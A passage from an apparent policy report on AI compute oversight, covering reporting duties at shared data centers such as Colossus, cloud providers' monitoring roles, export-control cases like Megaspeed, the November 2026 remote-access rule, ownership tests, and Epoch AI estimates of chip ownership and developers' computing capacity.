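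Musk has claimed a right to reclaim the chips if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. If this right exists, it would work faster than any notice period. Willison comments that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. SpaceX's summary of the agreements in its amended prospectus doesn't include this right, only the right to leave on notice.

Ninety days is also long enough for a new user to train a large model. Suppose a developer takes over 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed. Together the chips do 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so they would reach the threshold in Biden's order, 10^26 operations, in about 29 days. A developer could start and finish such a run between two annual reports. To detect this, a rule would have to require a report soon after the user changes.

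### Who reports when rivals share a site

SpaceX is the obvious company to report on Colossus 2 because it operates the site and knows which chips each customer has. But it competes with Anthropic, one of those customers, and would have a commercial reason to read detailed records of Anthropic's jobs, which could reveal when a new model was coming. SpaceX would also be the only source on its own training there, since no outside customer would be involved who could contradict it.

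If developers file the reports instead, the regulator could count some chips twice and miss others. Anthropic would report its GPUs at Colossus 2, about 100,000 of them, and SpaceX, which is also a developer, might report them too because it possesses the whole site. If SpaceX reported only the chips it used for Grok, nobody would account for chips that stood idle or went to a smaller customer.

It would be better for SpaceX to report how many chips each user has and from what date, listing its own model team as a user. Each developer would separately report its training runs to the regulator. SpaceX wouldn't need to see Anthropic's report, and the regulator could check both developers' claims against the chip allocations SpaceX reported.

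Even then, SpaceX would supply the figures for its own team. The electricity supplier or the companies that lease chips to SpaceX could provide independent evidence.

SpaceX's deal with Cursor, which makes AI coding software, is harder to classify. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with GPU capacity and took an option to buy the company. The deal also allowed for the two to develop models together. A jointly trained model would have two developers, and both should report it. By December, Second Order by TKN listed Cursor among the products SpaceX's AI segment sells, which suggests SpaceX had used the option. If so, an outside customer became part of the provider, and the chips it used may have gone from "rented" to "internal" without any change in what ran on them.

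### What a provider can see without reading customer data

The main account of what cloud companies could do for regulators is by Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They give providers four roles:

- A securer protects models and data from theft.
- A record keeper stores information about who used how much computing power.
- A verifier checks customers' identities and whether their activities match what they have reported.
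- An enforcer limits or cuts off customers who break the rules.

They compare this to the duties of banks, which must identify their customers and keep payment records. The proposal depends on the technical claim that providers can learn two important things about a job from information they mostly already have.

A provider can estimate how much computing power a job has used without opening the customer's files. It knows how many chips the customer had, for how long, and roughly how heavily the chips were used. If 20,000 chips each ran at 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 60 days, the customer used about 4 × 10^25 operations.

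The other is the type of job. In a large training run, thousands of chips typically work in step for weeks and constantly exchange data. Inference tends to rise and fall with the number of users, and the work is split among many smaller groups of chips. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could probably develop methods to distinguish training from inference using basic technical data.

Providers can't currently see what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hoped that "confidential computing", which protects data even while a chip is processing it, might eventually let customers prove such details without revealing the rest. They also warned that customers might try to disguise their jobs, and didn't settle how to classify jobs reliably if they did. Customers could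 disguise a run by splitting it between providers, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warned about two years later.

### When the provider is itself a tenant

Heim and colleagues focused on companies that "own and operate data centers". CoreWeave does not fit that description well, since it leased essentially all of its 49 data centers at the end of March 2026. But it owns and runs the machines inside, so it can still measure how customers use them and disconnect a customer. It depends on its landlords mainly for power and some physical security.

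Leasing the chips doesn't weaken the account much either. Under its December lease, SpaceX will rent GPUs from a company managed by an Apollo affiliate, but SpaceX will run them and can keep the records. A rule that defined the provider as the chips' owner would put the duty on the lessor, which probably has no way to measure anything.

Resale does more damage, because it splits the information between companies. In the Ward County chain, the four roles would probably fall like this:

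| Role | Nscale | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects the machines and the hall | Protects its customers' accounts |
| Record keeper | Has measurements from the hardware | Has the customers' names and reservations |
| Verifier | Can tell that a job looks like training | Can tell whose job it is |
| Enforcer | Can cut off Microsoft | Can cut off one developer |

Suppose Nscale notices that 50,000 chips have been working in sync for a month. It can report a likely training run, but the only customer it can name is Microsoft. Microsoft knows that a developer has reserved 50,000 chips but may not receive Nscale's measurements. The regulator can match the two reports only if both companies identify the machines in the same way, for instance by serial number or shared contract number. With another reseller in the chain, the regulator would need a third matching record.

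If its contract with Nscale allows it, Microsoft could install its own monitoring software on the rented machines and then do nearly everything that Heim and colleagues expected of a provider. A regulator should therefore ask which company receives the hardware measurements before deciding which one has to report. If the customer at the end of the chain were offshore, its identity would be harder to verify.

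### When one customer takes the whole building

When a provider sells an entire building to one customer, that customer is easier to identify, at least for the provider. Lambda plans a site in Kansas City with more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs for a single customer it has not named. Crusoe is developing a campus of up to 1.5 gigawatts in Texas for a tenant that is also undisclosed. A regulator with the power to demand an answer could learn both names by asking the companies.

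A fixed fee makes it harder to establish how much computing power a customer used. Heim and colleagues expected providers to have usage data partly because they need it for billing. But Anthropic pays SpaceX a fixed fee after the first months, so the invoice is the same whether the chips at Colossus 1 are busy or idle. SpaceX can calculate the most that Anthropic could have computed in a month by assuming that every chip ran at full speed. It would need measurements from the machines, or at least from the power supply and the network, to find out how much Anthropic actually computed.

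SpaceX presumably takes some of these readings to keep the building running. Electricity use alone would not show whether a customer is training a model or using one to answer questions, because answering questions around the clock with a popular model can use nearly as much power as a training run. Traffic between the chips would be a better guide. SpaceX's summary of the agreements does not cover what the company may monitor, and a customer renting from a competitor has good reason to insist that its landlord record as little about it as possible.

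Enforcement also becomes cruder. A provider with many customers can close one account without affecting the others, but if SpaceX cut the power at Colossus 1 to stop one dangerous job, it would also stop every other job on more than 220,000 GPUs, including those serving Claude's subscribers. Cutting the power makes sense only if Anthropic can't or won't end the job itself.

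## Establishing who is behind an offshore customer

Export control is the part of compute oversight where doubts about who controls AI chips have already led to blacklistings and criminal charges. Some Chinese companies rented the computing power of restricted US chips from cloud companies, which was generally treated as lawful until November 2026. Others, according to US prosecutors, received the chips themselves through unlicensed shipments, known as diversion.

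An official looking into an offshore customer should decide early whether to look for a rental or a diversion. In a rental, the chips are where the provider's records show them, but it is hard to find out who uses them. In a diversion, the buyer's name may be accurate while the servers are in another country. A complete customer list would identify the user in a rental but might not help with a diversion.

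### Chinese companies as cloud customers

The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States. Oracle could not have shipped those chips to China without a license. But the chips stayed in American data centers, where ByteDance used them over the internet, and the law did not clearly treat that service as an export. Oracle knew who its customer was, so better records would have changed nothing.

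The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* traces the gap to advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security took the view that its powers did not cover cloud services.

IAPS cites reports that these rentals could give Chinese companies remote access to 670,000 H100-equivalents, and calculates that this would raise China's total advanced computing power by about 60 percent. That implies a starting stock of about 1.1 million. The actual stock depends heavily on how many chips reached China unlawfully, which nobody knows well. The same rentals would add only about a third to a stock of 2 million but would nearly double a stock of 700,000.

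### What officials knew about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, is the best-documented case of suspected diversion. According to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026), it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates between 2023 and November 2025. Bloomberg called it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Officials in two countries suspected the company long before the public did.

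| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Owners | 7Road International, a Singapore company, became Megaspeed and passed to Huang Le Limited |
| November 2023 | Owners | Swiftdata, a newly formed company, became Megaspeed's only shareholder |
| 2024 | US Commerce Department | Noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Opened its own investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases |
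| May 2025 | US Commerce Department | Asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia | Put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| June 2025 | US and Singaporean officials | Inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang |
| November 23, 2026 | Bureau of Industry and Security | Announced restrictions on Megaspeed and six related companies |
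| December 8, 2026 | US Justice Department | Unsealed an indictment over servers diverted to China |

The US entries for 2024 and 2025 come from a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026). The information on the Singapore investigation comes from *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026).

In November the bureau put the seven companies on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that cannot receive most controlled US goods without a license. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. As Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, the bureau did not state that any diversion had taken place.

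Two weeks later, prosecutors went further, accusing a Chinese electronics executive in an indictment of working with other businessmen on Megaspeed's behalf to divert servers to China. Political Wire's *U.S. Says a Chinese CEO Diverted Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes an Associated Press report on the indictment. No court has ruled on these allegations. Megaspeed announced on November 12 that a US law firm would inventory its graphics processors and check its compliance with export law.

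The inventory matters because Megaspeed could have been renting servers in Malaysia to Chinese companies over the internet, diverting the servers themselves to China, or doing both with different machines. An investigator would need to know the location of each machine as well as the names of the customers.

Megaspeed's ownership records led to Swiftdata and to one man listed as the sole director of both companies. When a reporter visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, an interior design firm was occupying it. An official who traced the shares correctly would have learned who was responsible for Megaspeed on paper, but not who had paid for the servers or who was using them.

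The payment trail gave a better lead. One of the six related companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba and owns no reported stake in Megaspeed. Liang explains that Apex had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed. This gives investigators a company to question that they would not have found in the share records, though it does not establish that Alibaba used the servers.

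Officials should be cautious about relying on a supplier to vet its own customers. Megaspeed described itself as an official Nvidia cloud partner, and Nvidia stopped selling to it a month after investigators asked for the sales records. Officials have since scrutinized reports of close ties between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Alice Huang. Even without such ties, a supplier that sells billions of dollars of goods to a customer has a reason not to investigate that customer closely.

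### The wider run of diversion cases

In another 2026 indictment, prosecutors allege that servers built by the American manufacturer Supermicro went to China in breach of the export rules. By mid-November the Department of Justice counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. They are accused of smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars in total.

A manufacturer's sales records can show who first bought a server, but not where it is a year later. Officials investigating a diversion case therefore have to question the first buyer, who may know where the server went next, even when the buyer's ownership and payment records look ordinary.

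Six investigations are also too few to measure the trade. They show that prosecutors think large shipments got through, but the number of cases the government finds depends on where it looks and how many investigators it has.

### Why the estimates of diversion are so wide

Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China unlawfully in 2024 and 2025. China acquired about 400,000 through official channels from 2022 on. By these figures, diversion supplied between 0.75 and 4 times as much computing power as official sales.

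Megaspeed alone shows how a range can become so wide. If all $4.6 billion went on H100s at $40,000 each, including their share of the server, it bought 115,000 H100-equivalents. If it went on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at $65,000 each, it bought about 71,000 chips. Each does the work of roughly 2.5 H100s, so the total would be about 177,000 H100-equivalents. Anywhere from none to nearly all of the chips could have gone to China, so this one company could add anything from zero to about 177,000 H100-equivalents to the estimate.

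Repeating this for every suspicious buyer increases the uncertainty. Invoices and customs records often give a price without the chip model, and two investigations may cover some of the same servers. Nobody knows how many shipments investigators missed, so an estimate has to include an allowance for them, and reasonable people will choose different allowances.

Even the low end of the range is large enough to matter for policy. The range is much less helpful to an official who needs to know whether a particular Chinese developer could train a particular model, because it describes a country's total, not one company's cluster. Chips scattered among hundreds of buyers would also be less useful for a big training run than the same number in one place.

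### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The general exception for renting computing power to Chinese companies ended on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to an overseas data center if the supplier knows that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

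Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the rule's threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a cluster that size would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers rentals far smaller than a frontier training cluster.

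The threshold seems to apply to the total for all such customers at a site. Ten Chinese customers with 80 H100s each would together have 800 and exceed it, although none would look important alone. Data centers networked to work as a unit also count together. An operator close to the limit therefore has to know who its small customers are.

The rule also covers a change of customer after the chips have arrived. If a data center in Malaysia first serves local banks and later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer, whoever makes the change, such as the owner or operator, needs a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale. A check at the time of export would miss such a change, just as an ownership register missed the change when Anthropic took over Colossus 1.

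Companies have to investigate direct and indirect ownership or control of their customers. Including control could make the check much more useful, depending on how the bureau interprets the term. A provider that looks only at share registers might clear a customer whose entire budget and workload come from a Chinese company.

The license requirement exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, and this exemption will be difficult to police. In principle, ByteDance could use a rented cluster for its video recommendations without a license but need a license to train a language model on the same machines. Because a provider can't normally see what a customer is training, it would have to rely on the customer's description of the work unless its contract allowed stronger checks.

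Data centers already providing significant computing power to such customers have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Any list of Chinese cloud customers compiled before then could quickly go out of date. The legal status of older rentals is also in dispute, because Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about past deployments contestable. An official writing up an older rental should record its dates and terms without assuming it was lawful or unlawful.

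The bureau also imposed a license requirement on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the companies involved meet reporting requirements. Whether a sale needs a license can therefore depend on the customer's parent company, since a US parent can remove the need for one and a Chinese parent can create it.

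### Requiring cloud companies to identify customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule for US companies that rent out computing infrastructure. It would have required them to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, make sure that foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal appears never to have become a final rule.

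It treated resellers sensibly. A foreign reseller would have kept identity records on its own customers, and the US company would have been responsible for making the reseller do so.

Cloud companies objected that they would have to pay for staff and systems to check documents from many countries, and that an ordinary customer who wanted a few machines for an afternoon might face a long delay. They also expected to lose business, since a foreign customer unwilling to reveal its owners could rent the same Nvidia chips from a provider outside the United States.

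The objection about lost business was strong when the duty fell only on American providers. It is weaker now because the November rule covers US-controlled chips in overseas data centers, no matter who owns the provider. A customer can still turn to Chinese-made chips or to a provider that ignores the rule.

Checking who owns every customer could be too expensive, but checking large customers would not be. At $3 per chip per hour, renting 5,000 H100s for a year costs about $131 million. Any provider signing a contract of that size will investigate whether the customer can pay, and could ask about its owners at the same time. Small customers whose rentals add up are harder to deal with. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. This would be expensive, but officials would have far fewer machines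 to examine.

A version of customer identification already applies inside China. In January 2026 the United States began considering licenses for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to Chinese buyers. One condition, published in the Federal Register, requires the company receiving the chips to screen its own users to keep unauthorized parties from getting remote access. US officials therefore depend on a Chinese company to report honestly on its Chinese customers. They have some leverage because they can refuse to license the next shipment, but they may have no independent way to check what the company reports.

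### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau of Industry and Security explicit power over remote use of controlled chips. The House of Representatives passed its version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Senate version, S. 3519, was before a committee when IAPS reviewed it.

The bill still matters after the November rule, partly because it could cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas. The rule probably doesn't, since those chips never leave the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* describes the rule as dealing with data centers in third countries, and the license requirement depends on an export, a re-export or a transfer abroad. The bill would also strengthen the bureau's position if a company went to court and cited the old advisory opinions.

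The main criticism of the Senate text is that it covers only "infrastructure as a service", the rental of basic machines on which the customer installs its own software. IAPS objects that a developer can also train a model through a managed platform, where the cloud company runs the machines and software and the customer supplies the data and instructions. The text would cover a Chinese developer that trained a model on 5,000 chips in rented bare machines, but not if it used the same chips through a managed service.

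IAPS recommends adding managed platforms, including any service that lets a customer develop, train, fine-tune or operate an AI model. This seems right for any purpose that depends on computing power, because the chips do the same work under both kinds of contract.

The House text is broader and appears to cover finished software used over the internet. That could let the bureau control who may use American AI models, as well as who may rent American chips. The Commerce Department has already tried to restrict models by other means. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut off access. However, IAPS considers it unclear whether existing law covers someone who only uses a model remotely. IAPS worries that a very broad definition would give the government sweeping power over ordinary software, but it also sees a chance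 for Congress to set clear limits.

The two chambers also have to settle whom the law covers. The Senate text applies to companies located or headquartered in China or a few other countries, and to anyone subject to those countries' jurisdiction. The November rule also takes the ultimate parent into account, so it clearly covers a Singapore company owned by a Chinese one. That company might argue that it falls outside the Senate definition.

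### Counting to 50 percent

The Affiliates Rule addresses the problem by applying a 50 percent test to share ownership, but it is still suspended. The first suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, and the restrictions would have returned automatically the next day. Four days before the deadline, the bureau filed the extension to January 10, 2027.

The bureau gave no reason, but the timing suggests that trade diplomacy played a part. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China had extended a suspension of its own for the same two months, as part of an agreement reached in trade talks with the United States. Whether the Affiliates Rule returns in January may depend more on those talks than on how well the rule works.

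Applying the rule to two layers of ownership takes some care. Suppose a listed company owns 60 percent of HoldCo, and HoldCo owns 45 percent of ServerCo, which wants to buy AI servers. A second listed company owns 10 percent of ServerCo directly. Independent investors hold the rest.

The obvious method is to multiply the ownership stakes down the chain. The first listed company's share of ServerCo is 60 percent of 45 percent, or 27 percent. Adding the other 10 percent gives 37 percent, which looks safe.

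According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the shares that count include those held by unlisted companies that are themselves restricted because of who owns them. A listed company owns over 50 percent of HoldCo, so HoldCo is restricted and its whole 45 percent stake in ServerCo counts. The other 10 percent brings the total to 55 percent, so ServerCo is restricted too.

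| Listed company's share of HoldCo | Is HoldCo restricted? | Share of ServerCo that counts | Is ServerCo restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | 45% + 10% = 55% | Yes |
| 50% | Yes | 45% + 10% = 55% | Yes |
| 49% | No | 10%, or 32% at most if the indirect share is multiplied through | No |

A sale of 1 percent of HoldCo's shares could therefore free ServerCo from the restrictions without changing its managers, machines or customers. The bureau tried to limit this problem by treating a significant minority stake as a red flag that calls for further investigation. Paul, Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions* adds that shared directors can raise similar concerns.

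When the rule is in force, an exporter that knows a customer has listed owners must work out what percentage those owners hold or obtain a license. The government's screening list omits companies that are restricted only through their owners, so a search for "ServerCo" would find nothing. The exporter has to trace the shares to the ultimate beneficial owners, often through foreign company registers of uneven quality.

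The bureau expected the first year's suspension to save exporters only 245 license applications. That figure leaves out any sales companies would otherwise abandon and the time they would spend checking customers that turned out to be unrestricted, which is probably a larger burden than the applications.

### A tenant with no shares

Suppose independent investors own all of ServerCo, which buys 20,000 chips and rents all of them to a listed Chinese company for five years. ServerCo passes the 50 percent test because listed parties own none of it, but the listed company chooses every job the cluster runs.

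Changing the ownership threshold would not help, because the customer renting the chips owns no shares in the company that buys them. The official has to examine both the customer and the buyer.

The legal tools cover different parts of this problem:

| Situation | Affiliates Rule, if it returns | November rule on remote access | Remote Access Security Act, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company 55 percent owned by listed parties buys servers | Covered | Covered only if large amounts of computing power go to Chinese companies | Covers remote access, not the purchase |
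| A Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia from independently owned ServerCo | Not covered by a check on ServerCo's owners | Covered | Covered, if the final text includes that type of service |
| The same company rents 5,000 H100s in Texas | Not covered by a check on the provider's owners | Probably not covered | Covered, if the final text includes that type of service |
| A Singapore reseller rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia and passes them to a Chinese company | Not covered by a check on the reseller's independent owners | Covered as indirect access, if the supplier knows | Depends on how the final text treats resale |

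Resellers are the hardest of these cases in practice. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't avoid liability by refusing to look. But an honest supplier may still see only a Singapore company with Singaporean owners. The official should ask the reseller for its customer contracts, find out who pays its bills, and ask which company's staff hold the accounts that can start computing jobs. If all the money and accounts trace back to one company that owns no part of the reseller, that company is very likely the real user.

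An identity check can correctly establish who a customer is without revealing that its servers have been moved to China, so officials also need inspections or technical checks on where the chips are.

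## Estimating owners and users from public evidence

When officials can't inspect a data center or demand to see a lease, they can still read company accounts, building permits and satellite images. The research organization Epoch AI has built three public datasets from such sources. One covers who owns AI chips, another estimates how much computing power the leading developers use, and the third describes individual data centers. Together they show fairly well which companies have the most computing power, but they rarely show who is using a particular cluster.

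### From chip sales to owners

The ownership dataset starts with the suppliers, because there are few of them and most publish their revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for this dataset gives the steps for Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI computing power:

1. Estimate how many chips of each model Nvidia has sold, using its revenue and typical prices.
2. Divide the sales among customers. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each company's part. For 2024, Microsoft comes out at about 21 percent and Meta at 11 percent.
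3. Compare the result with each customer's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 percent in 2025, Nvidia chips would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing budget. That seemed unlikely, so Epoch raised Meta's share to about 13 percent.
4. Adjust for discounts. Suppose hyperscalers make up half the market and pay 10 percent less than everyone else. The average price is then 95 percent of the full price and hyperscalers pay 90 percent, so each dollar buys them about 1.06 times as many chips as the average price implies.

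The customer shares are the weakest part of the estimate. Many servers reach their final owner through a manufacturer, so Nvidia itself has to estimate who its indirect customers are. The analysts' figures mostly date from 2024 or early 2025, and Epoch found only one for Oracle, from the research firm Omdia. For AMD's chips, Epoch carries Omdia's 2024 figures forward and gives Meta's share a range of 30 to 60 percent.

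Power capacity gives a better estimate for companies that disclose it. CoreWeave reported 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. The 197,000 new GPUs therefore needed 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts each. In 2025 CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts by December. Epoch converted this capacity into chips using the mix of models Nvidia was selling at the time, and arrived at about 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation. As a check, it calculated that renting out that many chips would have earned CoreWeave $4.93 billion, close to its actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

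### What the ownership figures show

Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the computing power in the dataset at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. Most of that came from Google's own TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or rented capacity.

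The dataset doesn't separately identify the owners of roughly a quarter of the computing power Nvidia had sold. Nvidia's total sales were more than 13 million H100-equivalents, so this share was over 3 million, nearly twice as much as OpenAI was using. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of it. Neoclouds are also the most likely to rent to little-known customers, so the ownership data is least detailed where officials would most need it.

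The totals can change a lot when a supplier publishes new information. Until March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips. Amazon then disclosed its own figure, and Epoch's *Changelog* (2026) records a cut to 1.4 million. At about two-thirds of an H100 per chip, the reduction amounted to about 720,000 H100-equivalents, more than the fleet of Elon Musk's AI company at the end of 2025. Two months earlier, Epoch had raised its estimate of Google's TPU computing power by 36 percent after experts said that Google had moved to newer models faster than Epoch had assumed.

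The figures are also nearly a year old, and the market is growing very fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page, updated in December 2026, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, compared with about 3.7 million for Google's whole TPU fleet at the end of 2025. The 71 percent is a reasonable starting point, but it is too old to quote as the present share.

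### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents

An ownership dataset shows almost nothing about OpenAI's computing capacity, because the company rents nearly all its chips. In September 2026 Epoch therefore released separate estimates of the capacity available to five leading developers, regardless of who owns it. The OpenAI estimate is the easiest to follow because OpenAI has published its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025.

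Epoch AI first had to decide what OpenAI meant by a gigawatt. Data-center companies usually quote IT power, but OpenAI's figure could also include cooling and other overhead. Epoch put the probability that OpenAI meant IT power alone at 90 percent. It also allowed for rounding and for mistakes in OpenAI's figure, which brought the middle estimate to 1,950 megawatts.

Epoch next had to estimate which chips the power supplied. OpenAI used mostly Nvidia chips in 2025, typically on contracts lasting several years. Epoch assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold about one quarter earlier, to allow for installation. An H100 or H200, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, needs about 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and network. A newer Blackwell chip needs about 2,090 watts but is rated at 2.53 times the speed of an H100.

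A simplified calculation starts with OpenAI's mix of chips, which by the end of 2025 was about 148 Hoppers for every 100 Blackwells. Those 248 chips draw 424 kilowatts and provide 401 H100-equivalents of computing power, or about 945 per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,900 megawatts gives 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's full model gives a slightly lower figure, 1.74 million, probably because it also includes some older, less efficient A100 chips.

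The 90 percent interval runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million, so the true figure could be about a quarter higher or lower than the headline estimate. Much of the downside uncertainty is about whether OpenAI's gigawatt figure includes cooling. If it did, the total would fall to just over 1 million, which Epoch considers surprisingly low. OpenAI could settle the question by stating what the figure covers.

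### Checking the estimate against spending

Epoch also tried to estimate OpenAI's capacity from its cloud bill, reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The method divides the year-end spending rate by the price of renting one H100-equivalent for a year. Epoch used it for Anthropic's 2024 capacity, for which no power figure exists. Anthropic was spending about $3.58 billion a year that December. Renting one H100-equivalent cost $17,082 a year, at $1.95 an hour for 8,760 hours, so Anthropic had about 209,000 of them.

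For OpenAI, the two methods compare like this:

| Date | From power (90% interval) | From spending (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The estimates based on spending and power nearly agree for 2025, but for 2024 the spending estimate is 32 percent higher. An annual bill doesn't show how fast a company was spending on December 31, and OpenAI's bill more than doubled from one year to the next. If most of the increase came late in 2025, the rate at the end of 2024 was lower than a smooth curve suggests. Epoch prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them for the exact dates in question.

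Power and spending figures lead to different estimates of Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025. The only power figure comes from a memo to investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its Amazon and Google chips. The memo may also be wrong, since OpenAI was describing a competitor to investors from whom it wanted money.

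Epoch assumed Anthropic had between about 1 and 1.9 gigawatts of power, which gives a middle estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents. A single Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic provides some support for this estimate. It held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, which makes a total far below a million hard to believe but doesn't confirm the rest.

### Which developers are hardest to measure

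| Developer | Middle estimate, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 | A competitor's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
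| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 1.3 | Company statements about two sites |

Estimates are least certain for the labs inside Google and Meta, which own most of the chips their labs use. Google and its lab do not exchange leases or invoices, so lenders and journalists have no such records to find. Outsiders know more about the capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic, even though both rent through long chains of contracts.

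Estimating how much of a company's computing power its AI lab uses involves a lot of guesswork. Epoch estimates that Google had about 3.42 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. Google has disclosed that around half of its AI computing power serves Google Cloud, which also runs DeepMind's models for business customers. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's work takes up 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent overall. For Meta, the main uncertainty is how many chips the company uses to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users. Epoch puts the AI lab's share of Meta's computing power at about half, and calls that estimate "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'".

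These intervals are too wide for a complete ranking. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes OpenAI's lead over DeepMind as narrow and uncertain, but Anthropic as almost certainly well behind OpenAI at that date. The figures measure available capacity, and some of the chips may have been idle.

### The leading developers' share of the world

By the end of 2025, suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but some were not yet installed. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running, and if it takes two, about 12 million. OpenAI's 1.74 million would be 11 percent of the larger figure and 15 percent of the smaller one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) therefore estimated that OpenAI accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating capacity, and the five developers together for probably less than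 half. It labeled both estimates as more tentative than Epoch's usual data.

The later estimates are consistent with this. The five middle estimates total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of 16 million. Dividing by 12 million instead gives about 51 percent, but slower installation would also lower the estimates for the labs inside Google and Meta.

More than half of the world's AI computing power was probably used for something other than frontier AI development, such as recommending videos or running smaller companies' models. An official who finds a large unexplained cluster, say 20,000 chips, therefore does not have good evidence of frontier development.

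The leading developers' share has probably grown since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, about three times as much as the year before.

### When the financing decides the answer

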